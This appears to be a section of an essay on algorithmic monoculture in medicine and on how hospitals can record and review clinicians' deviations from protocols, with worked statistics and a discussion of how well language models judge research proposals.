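Claude Code's methods were as varied as the humans', and it tried about three times as many analyses. Codex's methods were much more alike. Both agents used a narrower range of countries than the human teams and rarely included Eastern Europe, which a quarter of those teams did. Their estimates were broadly in line with the human ones. This comparison covers one research question and two agents working alone, so it does not show what happens when experts work with such agents. But it shows why an overall index of variety is a poor warning of growing uniformity, since the index could stay level while everyone stopped studying the same group of countries.

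To check whether practice is becoming uniform, a hospital can measure decisions that affect patients, such as the drug, dose and tests, separately from the wording of the notes. AI scribes will probably make notes read alike, which may matter little, but it matters more if all the doctors stop ordering a particular test.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

People often compare decision-makers who all rely on one algorithm to farmers who all plant one variety of a crop and can lose the whole harvest to a single disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts from this comparison. The equivalent happened in medicine with tight glucose control, when many hospitals adopted the same harmful target at about the same time.

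Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose doctors working independently each misdiagnose 5% of patients, and a shared norm cuts this to 3%. Average care improves. Without the norm, though, the chance that two doctors are both wrong about a patient is only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If both follow the norm and it causes all the remaining errors, that chance is 3%, and the second opinion adds nothing. The real gap is smaller, because doctors find the same cases hard even when they work independently.

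The same reasoning applies to a committee or a set of software tools. If *N* advisers make errors whose average correlation is *r*, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model answering forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

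Buying from several vendors helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation may only mean that certain events surprised everyone, which is Jo's point about difficulty. A hospital should still test two vendors' alerts on the same cases before assuming they will catch each other's mistakes.

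Hiring provides evidence from a system in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's screening software. The software's decisions were close to enforced, because employers rarely looked at applications it rejected. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. To bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply for about 25, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

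Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own recruiters or an algorithm that ranks candidates identically for both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm gets an independent judgment of the remaining candidates, which sometimes improves the total quality of hires more than the algorithm's extra accuracy would.

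The effect can be small. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Their recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and an algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use the algorithm, together they hire an average of 2.47 points of talent, compared with 2.48 if both use their recruiters.

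Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that the critics go too far (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They add that a single algorithm can combine the information of many, and that bias may be easier to find and remove when it is in one place. The point about bias also applies to hospitals, where correcting a shared norm corrects it for everybody.

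The point about jobs does not apply to diagnosis. A firm that rejects one applicant hires another, but when the norm misses one patient's illness, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work for a related reason, that it is structured differently from hiring.

### What uniform practice costs in learning

The objection to shared algorithms that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that people stop trying alternatives. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment has a few unlucky results early on and all the doctors rely on the same record, they all drop it, and no new results arrive to correct the impression. If several groups keep separate records, one of them will probably stay with the better treatment. Hedden and Raghavan proved that over a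 long enough period, a single shared record misses the better option more often than separate records do. Deliberate experiments can fix this, and so can a few people who do not follow the recommendation.

The cost of having too few such people can be calculated. Suppose the norm leads to complications in a share *p*₁ of cases and an alternative in a share *p*₂, and that a share *f* of all cases get the alternative. The total number of cases needed to detect the difference is about

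*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*f* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *f*)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Suppose the alternative halves complications from 10% to 5%. If half the cases get each method, the term in square brackets is 0.275. Dividing by 0.05² gives 110, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 860 cases. If only 1% of cases get the alternative, the term in brackets is 4.84, and the number of cases needed rises to about 15,200.

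| Share of cases that get the alternative | Cases needed | Time at 2,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 860 | 5 months |
| 10% | 1,800 | 11 months |
| 5% | 3,300 | 20 months |
| 1% | 15,200 | 7.6 years |

During the 7.6-year delay, about 15,000 patients get the inferior method, and about 750 of them have a complication that the alternative would have prevented. If cases were split evenly between the two methods, about 22 patients would have such a complication before the better method was identified and everyone could switch. If conformity reaches 100%, no number of cases is enough to compare the methods.

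Learning does not require much variation. In the table, cutting the alternative's share of cases from 50% to 10% only doubles the number needed. The number rises steeply below about 5%, which is where strict enforcement would push the share. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume the alternative halves complications, and few changes in practice do that. Detecting a drop from 10% to 7.5% would take more than four times as many cases.

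### Planned and unplanned variation

Defenders of uniform practice can fairly reply that the formula assumes the two groups of cases are comparable. When doctors deviate on their own initiative, they may use the alternative mostly on sicker patients. The alternative can then look worse overall even if it is better for every patient, much as the raw totals in the Kenyan trial may have made AI Consult look worse than it was. Collecting more cases would only make the wrong answer look more certain, and adjusting for illness helps only if the records show which patients were sicker. On this view, a hospital loses little by eliminating unplanned deviation if it tests alternatives in randomized trials.

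Planned trials are better evidence, as the reply says, but unplanned variation still has value. Somebody has to think of an alternative and try it before anyone will pay for a trial, and most questions in daily practice never get one. Some of the best evidence on discretion also came from practitioners who differed without any plan. If software had pushed every bail judge to the same release rate, the study comparing judges with software would have lacked the variation it needed. The study of drugs for adolescents also relied on local differences in prescribing.

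An institution that enforces a norm is also well placed to run trials, because it already controls which method its experts use. Where the evidence doesn't favour either of two methods, the software could assign one at random, with the patient's consent and an ethics committee's approval. The doctor could refuse the assignment for a stated reason. In the example above, giving the alternative to one patient in ten would answer the question in 11 months.

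## Recording deviations so that good ones change the standard

When experts deviate from the standard, they try alternatives that could be tested in trials. Hospitals learn little from these deviations because records show what a doctor did but seldom why, and nobody compares the results. The best-documented programmes that do record and study deviations use written protocols or human observers, so the evidence is about advice and monitoring, not AI that enforces a standard.

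### Protocols that expect clinicians to depart from them

Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group based in Utah, developed its method on ventilators, the machines that breathe for critically ill patients. Researchers there, led by the lung specialist Alan Morris, needed doctors to treat the control group of a trial consistently. They found that expert lung specialists chose very different settings from one another and were inconsistent in their own choices, according to slides from Intermountain Healthcare (2016). The researchers wrote a protocol and built it into the daily routine, so that its settings applied unless a clinician changed them. Intermountain encouraged clinicians to change the settings when a patient needed something else, and used the changes and the patients' results to revise the protocol.

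Brent James, who led the group's work on quality, generalized this into a method called shared baselines. Slides from ChristianaCare (2017), a hospital group in Delaware, list the steps. A team picks an important process, writes a protocol from the best evidence, makes it the default, and tracks both departures from it and patients' results. The last step is to "demand that clinicians vary based on patient need". According to the slides, every protocol is imperfect because evidence is often poor and expert consensus unreliable.

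Even a partly wrong protocol is useful, because deviations are only noticeable when everyone starts from the same protocol. The long-term aim, according to slides published by the American Hospital Association, is to eliminate variation that comes from professionals and keep variation that comes from patients.

James wants following the protocol to take the least effort. That raises conformity, but it also makes it easy to leave the default in place for a patient it does not fit. Telling clinicians that they must depart from the protocol when the patient requires it counters this, but probably has a weaker effect than the default. A hospital that copies the method should therefore be suspicious of a protocol that nobody ever changes, and review some of the cases where somebody should have changed it.

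Most of the evidence for Intermountain's success comes from Intermountain itself. It told the US Senate that clinicians need not follow its protocols absolutely, and that it had seen the same link between quality and cost in well over 100 types of case. This testimony does not show how much of the gain came from following the protocols and how much came from revising them.

### Plans built to collect deviations

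Boston Children's Hospital built its method around studying deviations. *Standardized Clinical Assessment and Management Plans* (Farias and Rathod, 2014) introduces the method with a nine-year-old girl who has had brief chest pains for four weeks, usually at rest but once while playing soccer. Her examination is normal, but her parents are frightened because a local high school football player recently had a cardiac arrest. Heart disease is extremely rare in children with chest pain, and cardiologists differ widely in how many tests they order.

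A management plan, known as a SCAMP, gives the doctor a recommended path for such a patient. Farias, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized clinical assessment and management plans revisited*, describe how it works:

1. A committee of doctors, nurses and other staff reviews the evidence and agrees on "sound" practice, without claiming that it is the best.
2. The committee writes down statements that later data could refute. For chest pain, one might be that children whose pain never comes with exercise do not need an ultrasound of the heart.
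3. Doctors fill in a form at each visit. They may leave the path whenever they think it right, and they record the reason at the time.
4. Statisticians analyse the deviations, the reasons and the results. The committee reviews them at least twice a year and revises the plan.

For chest pain, this process identified symptoms during exercise as one of the main reasons to order the ultrasound. Doctors then ordered fewer unnecessary scans and more appropriate ones. The girl's doctor should therefore not miss her one episode on the soccer field.

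Two other plans had low conformity scores, but the reasons for deviating showed that only one of the recommendations was wrong. Doctors followed only 20% of the recommendations to refer patients with a widened aorta to a genetic specialist. After the committee limited the advice to patients with worrying signs, symptoms or family history, adherence rose to 75%. In the plan for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, doctors kept seeing patients more often than recommended, which turned out to reflect the anxiety of parents and doctors who knew about a gene mutation. The hospital kept its recommendation, taught the doctors how the disease normally progresses, and safely lengthened the time between visits.

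Farias and colleagues reviewed more than 40 publications on the plans and report these changes, among others:

| Condition | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrowed aortic valve, widened with a balloon** | Ideal results | 40% | 69% |
| **Narrowed aortic valve, widened with a balloon** | Inadequate results | 30% | 9% |
| **Severe asthma** | Hours on continuous albuterol, which opens the airways | 24.9 | 17.5 |
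| **Adults with low-risk chest pain** | Hours in hospital | 22 | 9 |

The asthma plan also gives the clearest case for revising a norm after introducing it. The first version raised the use of a helium and oxygen mixture from 22% of patients to 60%. Later versions brought it down to 14%, and patients did no worse. If the hospital had stopped at the first version and enforced it, doctors would have kept giving the gas to many patients who did not need it.

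*Health Affairs* published the first overall results in 2013. Credentialing Resource Center's *Flexible plans, not clinical practice guidelines, reduce variation and improve care* reports that medical expenses fell by 11% to 51% for six conditions. Most of the studies are quality-improvement projects at hospitals that adopted the method early. Farias and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, warn that failed attempts probably went unpublished and that few studies looked for harm. The results make the method worth copying, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

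Reviewers judged about half of the deviations unjustified, usually because they reflected a doctor's arbitrary preference or a family preference that the reviewers did not accept, or because they were poorly documented. A hospital should expect a similar mixture, though some of the poorly documented deviations may have been justified.

### Recording what crews and hospitals do well

A deviation record contains only what somebody flagged. American Airlines took a different approach in 2018, when it set up a Learning and Improvement Team to study why flights go well. The team's first recruits were pilots who already observed crews for the airline's line operations safety audits, according to American Airlines' *Trailblazers into Safety-II*.

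*AA Learning and Improvement Team (LIT)* (Kwasny and Kerrick, 2021) describes observers who sort what they see under the headings "learn", "plan", "adapt" and "coordinate". Under "learn", they note whether pilots apply something they learned earlier or discuss what happened. Such a record could preserve actions like the captain's handling test on Qantas flight 32, which appeared in no manual and which a list of errors would leave out.

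American Airlines' *ESG Report 2021* (2021) describes the programme as a complement to the company's audits and flight recordings, which concentrate on what needs improvement. It says the programme gives a broader picture of the operation, but does not claim that it reduces accidents. Observers see many successful flights, but most of what crews do on those flights does not contribute to their success, so finding out which habits matter would require a comparison with flights that went badly.

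Hospital researchers use a method called positive deviance. They find the hospitals with unusually good results, interview staff to learn what they do differently, and then check in a larger group whether the same practices are associated with better results. Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues used it in the United States to study how quickly hospitals reopen a blocked artery after a heart attack. They found that treatment tended to be faster at hospitals that, among other practices, let the emergency doctor activate the catheterization laboratory, where the artery is reopened, without waiting for a cardiologist.

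The larger check is essential because a researcher who visits only the five best hospitals and finds that all of them hold a morning meeting doesn't know whether the worst hospitals hold one too. Luck also puts some hospitals, especially small ones, at the top in any one year. The method compares whole hospitals, so it can miss a good deviation by one doctor at an average hospital, which a deviation record could find.

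### What to do with a flagged deviation

The following procedure combines these methods for a hospital whose software flags deviations. Other institutions could adapt it.

1. **Ask for a short reason at the time.** Later, the doctor will have forgotten or will remember a tidier version. A menu of reasons takes two seconds and is easy to count, but busy people tend to pick the first option. To measure this, the software can shuffle the order. Suppose a menu has five options and the hospital collects 400 answers. If doctors read the menu, each position should get about 80. If the top position gets 200, about 150 of the answers were probably automatic. A free-text or dictated reason says more but takes longer. A doctor who deviates ten times a day and spends 20 seconds on each loses about 12 hours a year. Asking about a random one in five cuts that to between two and three hours, but also records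 only a fifth of the good ideas.

2. **Let the expert proceed.** The software should accept the reason without judging it and without making the doctor wait. The cost is that bad deviations go ahead too, except for the few errors that justify a block. The step fails if the software rejects short answers or keeps asking, because doctors then learn which words get them past the screen.

3. **Send the case to peers.** Two specialists who do not manage the doctor should each judge it separately, without the doctor's name, before they compare notes. A gatekeeper can ask the doctor for missing facts. At first the reviewers should not know how the patient fared, because a bad outcome makes a reasonable decision look careless. Review takes a lot of time. Clinics that used the Boston plans for three childhood heart conditions recorded 216 deviations in 484 visits. At ten minutes per case, two reviewers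 would need 72 hours between them. A hospital can review a random sample instead, plus every case where the patient came to serious harm. Peers may also excuse colleagues or share the norm's blind spots, so one reviewer should come from another hospital.

4. **Group similar deviations.** A group needs the same action, for the same kind of patient, for the same reason. "Withheld the anticoagulant" is too broad, because it puts patients with an eye bleed together with patients whose doctor misjudged their risk. A definition that is too narrow leaves three patients in each group and nothing to compare. The committee should define the groups before it sees any outcomes. Otherwise it can redraw them until one looks impressive.

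5. **Compare outcomes.** For each group, the analyst finds similar patients who received the standard treatment. The hospital has to choose an outcome that matters to patients and a date by which to measure it. Sicker or healthier patients may end up in the deviating group, so the result can only suggest what to test.

6. **Test the promising ones.** A randomized trial settles most doubts but costs money, needs patients' consent and can take years. A deviation that is cheap, reversible and plausibly harmless may not need one if the hospital only wants to permit it. Making it the standard for everyone needs stronger evidence.

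7. **Change the norm or explain why not.** The committee can add an exception, widen the permitted range or replace the default. It should answer by a fixed date and tell everyone who recorded the deviation, through the gatekeeper if necessary. When a committee never replies, doctors soon stop giving reasons. A change also has to reach the software, and the hospital should remove the old flags from the scores of doctors whose deviation was right.

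If the evidence favours neither the norm nor the deviation, the hospital can also leave the matter open, no longer flagging the deviation but still recording it.

### A worked example

Suppose a surgical department's norm is to leave a drain in the wound after a certain operation. Some surgeons leave the drain out when the wound is dry and record that reason. After a year, the committee has 400 patients to compare:

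| | Patients | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm (drain)** | 340 | 34 | 10% |
| **Deviation (no drain)** | 60 | 3 | 5% |

The deviation seems to halve complications, but there were only three cases. The 95% interval for the difference in complication rates runs from about 1 percentage point worse to 11 percentage points better. If leaving the drain out made no difference, a group of 60 would still have three or fewer complications about one time in seven. A committee that looks at 20 useless deviations, each with 60 patients, should expect two or three of them to look this good by luck.

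The surgeons may also have left the drain out mainly in patients who were going to do well anyway. The same totals could break down like this:

| | Norm | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk patients** | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| **High-risk patients** | 30 of 140 (21%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| **All patients** | 34 of 340 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Here the deviation has no effect. The whole difference arises because 83% of the patients without a drain were low-risk, compared with 59% of those with one. The department can check this if its records show who was high-risk, but they may not show it if the surgeons judged the risk by looking at the wound.

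The next step is therefore to run a trial before changing the norm. If the true rates are 10% and 5%, about 430 patients in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two methods. A department with 400 such patients a year would need just over two years to run the trial. If three similar departments joined, it would take under seven months.

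Meanwhile, surgeons should stay free to leave the drain out of a dry wound. The evidence leans in their favour, and at the worst end of the interval, leaving it out would add about one complication per 100 patients.

### Could an AI sort the good deviations from the bad?

Reviewing deviations takes specialists' time, so hospitals will be tempted to give the job to a language model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of how that would go, though it comes from a different field. It measured how well models judge proposals for research on AI safety, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Reviewers have to judge these proposals, like new deviations, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

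Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals that a model had written. They scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and gave one proposal at least two points more than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure could be off by about 10 points.

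Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A hospital can learn more from the models' mistakes than from their overall scores. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions about a research problem, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question well, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. A model that reviews deviations might likewise favour a doctor who writes a fluent reason over one who types "eye bleed". Changing the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated preferences by as much as 25 percentage points.

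Giving the models examples of the researchers' choices did not reliably help. Some models picked up shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model given a hospital panel's past verdicts might likewise learn the panel's preferences instead of what is good for patients.

These results transfer only partly to medicine. Doctors know far more about why an anticoagulant is dangerous after a bleed than anyone knows about which safety research will prove useful, so a model may do much better on deviations with a textbook reason. The physicians who reviewed AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya considered more than nine in ten of them sound. The results apply best to new deviations that no guideline covers, which are the ones that could improve the standard. The researchers' choices are also an imperfect benchmark. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither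 the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Models do better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems that required designing experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts and needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

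A hospital could use a model to sort clinicians' free-text reasons for deviating into groups, search the notes for differences between patients that would bias a comparison, and draft the design of a trial. The panel reviewing deviations would still decide which ones are worth testing, and those would be judged good or bad by their outcomes.

If a vendor says that its model can also do the panel's job, the hospital can test it on old deviations whose results are known but hidden from the model. The model has to identify which patients did better than similar patients under the norm. About 380 cases would measure its accuracy to within 5 percentage points. The model's training data must not include the results, and human reviewers should judge the same cases for comparison.

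The human reviewers need checking as well. Before discussion, pairs of safety researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which reached 68% only for judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about afterwards. A panel can have each reviewer record a confidence level after discussion, and cases that leave the reviewers unsure can wait for outcome data.

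### Where the procedure breaks down

Some deviations are too rare for one hospital to study. If its surgeons use one four times a year, the hospital needs 15 years to collect 60 patients, and by then the operation may have changed. Hospitals can pool their records, but only if they describe deviations in the same way. Without pooled records, the panel can only judge whether the doctor's reason makes medical sense and, if it does, leave the doctor free to act on it. The panel is limited in the same way when a patient has a combination of illnesses that nobody has seen before.

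Other outcomes take too long to appear. An anticoagulant prevents strokes over years, so a one-year comparison of patients who did and did not receive it will contain few strokes. A hospital can follow a quicker measure instead, but that may mislead. Tight glucose control, for example, brought patients' blood sugar closer to normal, but more of them died. The hospital can instead set a review date several years ahead and keep the reasons for the deviation on file until then.

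The most common failure is probably that experts give no usable reasons for deviating, as happened in the Dutch trial of anticoagulant advice. When a doctor explains the decision aloud to the patient, an AI scribe could copy the explanation into the record for the doctor to confirm. It would miss reasons that the doctor prefers not to say in front of the patient, such as a suspicion that the patient won't take the drug.

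Good records are of little use if nobody has time to read them. Farias and colleagues write that successful plans had clinical leaders with the authority to change practice, people who could analyse the data, and protected time for review. The early plans ran on paper forms, which limited their spread. Software can now collect the forms, but a small clinic still lacks the analysts and the committee. It could send its deviations to a regional panel that serves many clinics, which would also give each group of similar deviations more patients.
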